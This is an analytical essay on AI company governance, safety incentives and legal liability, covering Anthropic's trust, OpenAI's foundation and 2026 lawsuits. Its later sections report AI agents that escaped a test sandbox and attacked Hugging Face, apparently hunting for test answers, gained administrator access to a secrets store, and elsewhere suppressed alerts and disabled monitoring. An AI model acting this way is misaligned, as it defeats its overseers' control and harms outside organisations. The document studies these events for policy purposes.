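In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent, which they called "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter (2026) call the provision a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and Fortune (2026) described it in June as a power of Anthropic's investors.

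The conditions for dissolving the trust had changed by the time Anthropic listed. According to NPR, all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights must now approve, so any one founder can block this. Investors could previously have acted without the founders. The older accounts describe the company before its share sale, so they don't contradict NPR's.

If the founders' 50.1 percent counted towards that majority, their approval alone would carry the shareholder vote. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and Tallarita described the same alliance to NPR. So the employees' special votes seem to count, and the founders' share does not seem to be enough by itself.

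### The nonprofit above OpenAI

OpenAI chose a more direct form of outside control. Only the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint the directors of the for-profit company, and it can also remove them. Investors such as Microsoft own most of the shares but can't choose the board.

A charity can't freely hand its assets to investors, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its 2025 reorganisation. They agreed in return for several commitments:

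- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings and see its safety information.
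- Within a year, the foundation would have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

The first commitment goes well beyond Delaware's ordinary rule. A director of a normal public benefit corporation may decide that the profit from a release outweighs a small danger, but an OpenAI director must ignore the profit. She can still weigh the benefit of a medicine the model might help discover, because the mission is to benefit humanity.

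The foundation is less independent than these terms suggest. When the terms took effect, every member of its board except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. One of them was Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation also profits when the company does. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* contrasts Anthropic's trust, which governs without collecting profits, with the foundation, which can use the company's surplus to fund charity. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent would cost the foundation $6.5 billion at the October 2025 valuation. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they might well consider the research it could have funded.

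Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the "kill switch" paper, doubts the terms will last. He told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### A three-month delay

Suppose a safety team wants three more months to test a model that would bring in $3 billion during that time, and the chief executive refuses. The table shows who could overrule whom at each company.

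| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive refuses | The team can go to the board's safety and risk committee | The team can go to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who can order the delay | A majority of the board | The committee alone |
| If they back the chief executive | The trust can replace three directors, and the seventh with consent | The foundation's board can replace the company's directors |
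| If they order the delay | All seven founders and a shareholder majority can dissolve the trust, then change the board | The foundation's board could appoint different committee members |
| Who can go to court | Shareholders with $2 million in shares | Qualifying shareholders, and the attorneys general |

At Anthropic, the safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both came to the board through the trust. If they persuaded the trust's third director to join them in opposing Anthropic's chief executive, and the three directors whom the founders elect all supported him, the seventh director would decide the vote.

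That seat can also be empty. In early October 2026, the trust had still not replaced a director who left in May, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops. If the charter after the listing kept that rule, he could win a three-to-three vote on his own decision.

If the seventh director sides with Amodei, the trust has few options. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei itself. Replacing its own three directors would not help, because they already want the delay. To remove the seventh director, the trust needs a committee that includes Amodei's sister.

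Amodei's fellow founders could do more. He has only one of the seven votes on the founders' share. If four of the others thought the safety team was right, they could use the share to elect new directors. Together with the trust's three directors, they would easily outvote him.

If the board orders the delay instead, the founders could dissolve the trust only if they all agreed and shareholders then voted for it. A listed company usually takes several weeks to arrange such a vote. The safety team might have finished much of its testing by then, so the threat of dissolution matters more for the next dispute than for this one.

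At OpenAI, the committee could forbid the release, and Altman could not overrule it. The foundation's full board might replace the committee's members, but only under the scrutiny of two attorneys general. If the committee sided with Altman, the full board could still replace the company's directors. When the agreement took effect, though, most members of the full board were also company directors, so they would have had to replace themselves.

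A shareholder who sued either company over the decision would probably lose, whether she wanted the model released or held back, because a reasonable director could defend either choice. At OpenAI, the attorneys general have a stronger position than a shareholder if the directors put profit ahead of safety. But they would need evidence of the directors' motives, and might not get it until long after the release.

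OpenAI's outside check is formally stronger than Anthropic's, because a few people can stop a model without changing the board. Both checks still depend on someone telling part-time directors or trustees about a dispute. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter required the company to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trustees might never hear about an ordinary argument between a safety team and its boss.

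### When founders and staff agree

Tallarita worries about the people inside Anthropic as much as about its outside investors. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They have a reason to do so because they own shares, and a safety decision that hurts profits will lower the share price. Investors will also put pressure on the company.

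Anthropic's rule on employees' votes weakens this objection a little, because the employees who have pledged the most shares to charity have the most votes and will keep less of the money. But they may care a lot about the charities that would receive the rest.

In his 2023 article, Tallarita also used the idea of "amoral drift", from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a cautious company's shares are worth $80 but would be worth $100 if it stopped being cautious. A bidder who plans to drop the caution offers $90 a share. A shareholder who values caution may sell anyway, because his few shares won't decide the outcome. If enough shareholders do the same, the bidder wins. The founders' share prevents such a takeover at Anthropic, because nobody can buy a majority of the votes on the market, but it can't stop the founders themselves from becoming less cautious.

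Gadinis doubts that the trust could enforce a decision the founders opposed. The trustees don't manage the company, he told Ortutay, and "they may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors. He also told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed when Anthropic held back its Mythos model for several months in 2026, when the company felt it was ahead. That episode is weak evidence of what the trust could do if Anthropic were behind and the founders wanted to hurry.

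The trustees may also lack the knowledge to challenge the founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four in office in October was mainly an AI safety researcher. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Fried and Reiter object from the investors' side that both companies raise money from people who want profits, then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. The paper's title refers to the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing that an independent board would protect its social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales, and the independent board sued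 Unilever. An AI company's guardians could start a far more expensive dispute, which may explain why Anthropic's early investors wanted a way to remove them.

The prospectus warned investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at shareholders' expense. It defended the founders' control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports.

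Amodei answered the critics on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". But thezvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Even if Amodei is sincere, the trust is supposed to be able to overrule him, and his promise can't replace that power.

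OpenAI answered similar criticism in 2025 by saying that the nonprofit remained in control and would have more money for charity as the company grew. The prospect of more money also gives the nonprofit a reason to want the company to grow.

Gadinis is more hopeful about publicity. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to answer investors' questions regularly, and he thinks this could be as powerful as anything in its structure. That could help if investors ask about safety, but they may ask more often about delays to the next model.

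### Caps on profit

A company can also leave its executives in charge and change what they and its investors earn. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes how OpenAI formerly capped both investors' and employees' returns.

A cap on what investors can collect removes their reward for a very large gamble. If the company is worth *V* and the cap is *K*, investors receive whichever is smaller. Suppose a careful release would make the company worth $90 billion, while a rushed release has an even chance of making it worth $300 billion or nothing.

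| | Careful release | Rushed release |
|---|---|---|
| Average value to investors, no cap | $90 billion | $150 billion |
| Average value to investors, $1 trillion cap | $90 billion | $150 billion |
| Average value to investors, $100 billion cap | $90 billion | $50 billion |
| Average value to the nonprofit, $100 billion cap | nothing | $100 billion |

The $100 billion cap makes investors prefer the careful release, but the $1 trillion cap does not change their preference. A cap therefore has to be close to what the company could plausibly be worth, and a start-up with a cap that low will struggle to raise money. OpenAI said in December 2024 that investors putting in very large sums wanted conventional shares.

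As the last row shows, the nonprofit would gain an average of $100 billion from the rushed release and nothing from the careful one, because it receives everything above the cap. If the nonprofit also controls the company, the cap shifts the incentive to rush from investors to the people who are supposed to resist it. They may resist it better than investors would, but a company could avoid the problem by sending the excess to a public fund that has no say in releases.

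### Pay that depends on safety

Boards can tie executives' pay to safety. In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft said it would base a third of the individual-performance portion of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity. But safety is hard to measure. Transocean owned the *Deepwater Horizon*, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year, calling it the best year for safety in its history by its own measures. Those measures relied heavily on the rate of recorded incidents. After a public outcry, the executives donated the bonuses to the victims' families.

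An AI company could make the same mistake by rewarding its executives for a low number of reported incidents. They would earn more if nobody looked for incidents, or if the model misbehaved rarely but disastrously. Paying them for completed tests and repaired faults would be safer, provided that someone outside the company checked the tests and repairs.

Deferred pay avoids some of the measurement problem because the company waits to see what happens before paying. After the 2008 financial crisis, the economists of the Squam Lake Group proposed that large banks hold back part of senior managers' pay for several years and cancel it if the bank failed or needed a rescue. The withheld pay would be a fixed sum, not shares, so managers could not increase it by taking risks. An AI company could use a serious incident, rather than failure or rescue, as the condition for cancelling deferred pay.

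A clawback reclaims money that executives have already received. Since 2015, British rules have required banks to be able to reclaim some bonuses for at least seven years. American stock exchanges require listed companies, now including Anthropic, to recover executives' excess bonuses after correcting serious errors in their accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. That rule would not apply if a company's model killed a thousand people but its accounts were accurate.

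Most of Anthropic's shareholders agreed not to sell for 180 days after the listing, with exceptions for some earlier sales, according to Legal 500. If a model's dangerous behaviour appeared two years after its release, the staff who built it could have sold their shares long before. Holding some of the proceeds in a separate account would keep that money recoverable, but it would also give staff a reason to stay quiet about an incident until the account paid out.

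Even a very severe clawback may be too weak for executives with large shareholdings. Suppose that an executive owns shares worth *S*, that releasing a model early raises their value by a fraction *r*, and that the early release adds *q* to the probability of an incident after which she would lose everything. She gains about *rS* and can expect to lose about *qS*, so the threat deters her only if

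*q > r*

If the early release would raise the share price by 5 percent, she would prefer to wait only if it added more than five percentage points to the risk of an incident. An added risk of one point would not deter her, even if the incident could kill a million people. To deter her at one point, the company would have to be able to take more than five times what she owns. She could not pay that, so she is judgment-proof too.

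## Can courts hold developers responsible?

Damages, liability insurance and shared funds pay out only after someone shows that a developer is legally responsible for the harm. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove four things, each more likely than not:

- **Duty**: the developer owed her reasonable care.
- **Breach**: it failed to take that care.
- **Causation**: the failure caused her injury, and the injury was a foreseeable result.
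- **Damage**: she suffered a loss that the law compensates.

In a product liability case she proves a defect instead of a breach, but she still needs causation and damage.

### Criminals, warnings and agents

Someone else's crime does not automatically excuse a developer. Courts ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that has published a list of the ways criminals might misuse its model will struggle to argue that it was not. Plaintiffs often find it harder to show that the crime would not have happened without the model.

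Suppose 1,000 people each lose $100,000 to fraud. A model made 400 of the frauds possible, the other 600 would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which were which. Each victim can show only a 40 percent chance that the model made the fraud possible, so they all lose in court, and the developer pays nothing for $40 million of harm. If the model had made 600 of the frauds possible, every victim could win, and the developer would pay $100 million for $60 million of harm.

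In 1980, California's Supreme Court relaxed the requirement to prove causation for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug sold by many companies. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court let them collect from the manufacturers according to market share. The same rule would help a victim who can't tell which of several similar models a criminal used, but not one whose attacker might have succeeded without any model.

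Warnings can shift part of the loss to a user who ignored them. If a jury sets the damages at $10 million and puts 30 percent of the fault on the user, the developer pays $7 million. A warning on a chatbot's screen protects the developer much less against a claim by a stranger, because the stranger never saw it.

AI agents raise a different problem because they may do something nobody told them to do. Many computer crime laws apply only to people who knowingly break into a system, and an engineer who started a routine test may not have known that the agents would attack anyone. Negligence law doesn't require intent, and AB 316, which California passed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

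Someone harmed by an AI agent must still find the careless decision among the thousands made in building and testing it. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow a rule from product liability, under which a malfunction can itself be evidence of a defect. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still find for the developer.

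Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover damages for some economic and emotional injuries. Courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, the kind many cyberattacks cause. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles forced residents to move out.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

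Harm is easier to trace in chatbot cases than in most others, because the company usually has a record of what its system told the user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. She claimed that the app was defective and that its makers had been negligent. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words as speech and that the app was not a product.

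In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also kept Google in the case because it had allegedly helped develop the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, but it doesn't bind other courts.

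*Raine v. OpenAI* tests causation more directly. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. According to the family, those systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence is weak because ChatGPT writes its own replies. The terms of use also offer little protection if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers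 would ignore them. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious obstacle for his parents, who must show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

The family also wants court orders that would require OpenAI to verify users' ages and end conversations about suicide methods. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary on the case, observes that these orders amount to public policy. In October 2026, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* described the families' wrongful-death claims against OpenAI as allegations that did not by themselves establish liability.

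Two other suits concern people who were not using the chatbot. The estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT fed her son's delusions before a murder-suicide (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). In a California case, a plaintiff identified as Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a stalker who was later charged with four felonies (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). These cases resemble a catastrophe more than *Raine* does, because the victims had not chosen to use the product.

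### British Columbia and the call to the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. The province and the school district sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want punitive damages, changes to ChatGPT and repayment of costs, including the cost of a new school. The federal and provincial governments have each committed $100 million to the new school.

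OpenAI had flagged the killer's account in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company's reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. Its leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI closed the account, and the killer opened another. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

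These facts are strong evidence of foreseeability. Duty is less certain, because American law doesn't normally require anyone to report a danger that someone else poses. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976 for therapists whose patients threaten a particular person. The province would have to persuade a court to extend that exception to chatbot companies, or rely on its other claim, that ChatGPT itself encouraged the violence.

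Causation is also open to dispute. The province asserts in its lawsuit that one "telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But a court will ask whether the call probably would have prevented it. If there was a 70 percent chance that the police would have acted, and a 70 percent chance that their action would have prevented the tragedy eight months later, the combined chance is 49 percent, and the claim fails.

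The case could also discourage companies from investigating their own risks, as Ramakrishnan fears. OpenAI is legally exposed partly because its staff read the messages and wrote down their concerns.

OpenAI had not answered the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it, and might argue that a Canadian court would be more convenient. Victims and others had already filed 37 suits in the United States over the shooting.

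### States that sue under consumer law

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument about causation by suing under consumer protection law. They can win by proving that a company misled the public about its product's safety, without proving that the product killed any particular person.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman first, on June 1, 2026. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states each sued in their own courts on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence.

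OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states reply that new safeguards don't prove the chatbot is now safe enough, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The states' allegations were unproven when they filed.

The eight states seek penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want OpenAI to stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint mentions a "plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Judges normally fit an order to the violation they have found, so a state that proves only misleading claims about child safety is unlikely to win an order restricting OpenAI's research.

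### The attack on Hugging Face

California's suit is about that research. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. About 700 AI agents got out and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

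The known damage was small. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. By either account it was a near miss, and Weil would add punitive damages for incidents of this kind.

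Several attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites reporting that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and warns that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened his own investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

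California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company removed safeguards during testing, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies. He also cites the company's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence against it. Anthropic has told its investors to expect its public statements to be used against it in the same way.

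OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". This overstates the complaint, which Rijo notes describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders.

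Some of the other incidents were serious. Agents took data from Australian government websites, and in one case gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

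### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. Blocking a road and polluting a river are traditional examples. The state doesn't have to find an injured person and prove what she lost, and it can ask a judge to remove the danger before it hurts anyone else. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

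Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

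OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a limited number of organisations, not the public, and that it has since fixed the problem. But some of those organisations serve many people. The earlier incidents in the complaint include one at RubyGems, a repository of code that other programs rely on, and one at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

The other claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that anyone lost money by believing them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight. But OpenAI learned from the victim that its own agents had carried out a two-day attack. This therefore looks like the easier claim to prove, if OpenAI's promises were specific enough to be false.

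In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports about the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaving agents.

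He is right that OpenAI is not alone. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* reports that AI from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests. But common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lacked radios, an American appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless. Other companies' failures also would not make OpenAI's statements about its own testing true.

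Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, saying it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### Why 80 incidents could mean far more than 80 violations

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the suit names both the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, or $400,000 in total. But in cases about misleading statements, California courts have counted violations by the number of people misled or the number of times the company made the statements, rather than by incident.

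A California judge, for example, counted about 275,000 violations of two consumer laws in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants and fined the company $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court reduced this to $302 million in 2022. The table applies the maximum fine of $2,500 per violation to different ways of counting violations.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty for one defendant | Penalty for both |
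|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each misleading communication, if as many as in the mesh case | 275,000 | $687.5 million | $1.375 billion |
| Each misled user, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so a million is not an extreme assumption. But few of those users may have seen a statement about how OpenAI tests its models. A judge can also set a lower amount based on how serious and deliberate the violations were and what the defendant can afford. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

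### What a court order could do

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and return money it obtained improperly. The testing orders he seeks may matter more than any of these payments. They would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

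Such an order works like a safety regulation for one company, so its force doesn't depend on what OpenAI could pay after a catastrophe. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law faces a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A judge can also punish disobedience as contempt of court.

The details of a court order would be hard to write. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so an order that only required monitoring might achieve little. Evaluators such as METR have testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A judge would need independent experts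 to say whether that is good enough. An order would also bind only OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to test as before.

### Europe's new product liability rules

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after that date and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It expressly treats software, including AI that people use over the internet, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

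The directive deals with several of the problems that plaintiffs face in American courts:

- A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have the court presume it. The company can then try to disprove it.
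- A company's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm, although it can shrink if the victim was at fault.
- Victims can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as for some damage to property and personal data.

The directive also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect.

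Someone injured by a criminal who used a defective model would have an easier case in Europe. But a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The defence could excuse some of the least understood failures of frontier AI.

Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive also does not cover an experimental model that a company never placed on the market. Ramakrishnan lists internal use as a gap in American product liability too, which is one reason to prefer negligence law.

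A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped individuals and businesses with negligence claims. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what its AI system did, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement and planned to withdraw the proposal, which it formally did that October. Negligence claims over AI therefore still depend on each country's law.

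### The rulings to watch

The judge in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and an appeals court could decide the question. If it rules that the output is protected, many claims over what chatbots tell people could fail before reaching a jury, although claims over agents that break into computers probably would not.

A jury verdict in *Raine* could show whether a family can prove causation when the victim was already ill. A ruling on duty in the British Columbia case would show whether developers must report a dangerous user, and a ruling on causation would show how certain a plaintiff must be that a report would have helped.

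In California, the judge must first decide whether careless testing can be a public nuisance. If Bonta wins on that point, states could act after a near miss without waiting for someone to suffer large losses. The penalties could be trivial or run into billions of dollars, depending on how the court counts misleading statements.

An earlier dispute over evidence may affect all of this. Bonta has no full account of the 80 incidents, and OpenAI holds most of the records that would show what the agents did and who at the company knew. If the court makes OpenAI hand them over, the state can try to prove each incident separately. Otherwise, the state will have to rely largely on what OpenAI and its victims have chosen to disclose.

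## Does liability make companies more careful?

The economic case for liability depends on companies taking more care because they expect to pay damages. AI developers have paid too little for anyone to measure this effect, but economists have measured it in older dangerous industries. The best studies use a sudden change in the law that affected some companies more than others. Comparing rich companies with poor ones would prove little, because they also differ in skill, equipment and experience.

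### A ruling that protected parent companies

Large industrial groups often put each plant in a separate subsidiary. If a subsidiary can't afford to clean up its toxic waste, the government may try to collect from the parent. Before 1998, its chances depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary, or even if they could have controlled it. Courts elsewhere made them pay only in unusual cases, such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent now pays only in those unusual cases or if it ran the polluting plant itself.

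Suppose a subsidiary is worth $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of causing a $43 million cleanup, which is the average cost at the worst American sites. A parent that is liable for the whole cleanup would spend up to $2.15 million to remove that risk. A parent protected by limited liability can lose only the subsidiary, so it would spend at most $500,000.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether parents behave this way. They used federal data from 1994 to 2003 on toxic waste from plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. About half the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection. They compared these with plants in the other regions, including plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the regions with new protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into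 the ground, relative to plants in the other regions.

The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. Their output and employment barely changed, so the increase in waste did not come simply from producing more. It was concentrated in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts, because a parent company's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

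Companies report their own emissions, though a government audit found their figures accurate to within 3 percent in most industries. Weaker enforcement may also explain part of the result, if officials stopped pursuing subsidiaries that were nearly bankrupt. The increase in emissions after parent companies gained their new protection was modest, perhaps because plants still had to obey the ordinary rules on waste disposal.

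### Texas makes drillers post bonds

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which usually meant paying an insurer to promise the state money if the company went out of business without cleaning up. The state had struggled to collect from such companies. According to *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015), it collected only a third of the penalties it imposed on producers in 2001 and 2002, and most often failed to collect because the company had closed and had no assets.

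A company with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 percent of that a year, or $250 to $625, but could charge 15 percent, or $3,750, if the company had weak finances or a poor safety record. Many producers were so small that the premium mattered, and a fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000.

Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and renewal dates were spread through the year for reasons unrelated to safety. Boomhower (2019) used this timing in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* to separate the effect of the bonds from that of changes in the oil price. In the year the rule took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7 percent. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental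 records.

The environmental results below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Unplugged wells left behind by companies that closed, per lease | –65% |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | –25% |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | –69%, or –51% when compared with Louisiana |

The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that violations fell among small drillers but not among large ones. This fits the theory, because the large companies could already pay for the damage they caused. Part of the improvement came from the worst companies leaving, so the figures overstate how much more careful the remaining companies became.

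The fall in blowouts is harder to credit to the bonds. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, far more than a $25,000 bond. Before the law, the small producers responsible for a fifth of the state's output had about 40 percent of the blowouts. Even if they had stopped having blowouts, the total would have fallen by only about 40 percent, less than the actual fall of 51 percent. Something else probably contributed, but Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies to check.

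A bond this small also leaves most of the cleanup cost uncovered. Plugging a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds fell short of the average plugging cost in 11 of 13 states. On federal land, the average bond was once $2,122 per well, while cleanup cost $71,000. The government raised the minimum bonds, but in 2026 it proposed cutting them back to the levels of the 1950s and 60s (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026).

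### Moving the danger to a company that can't pay

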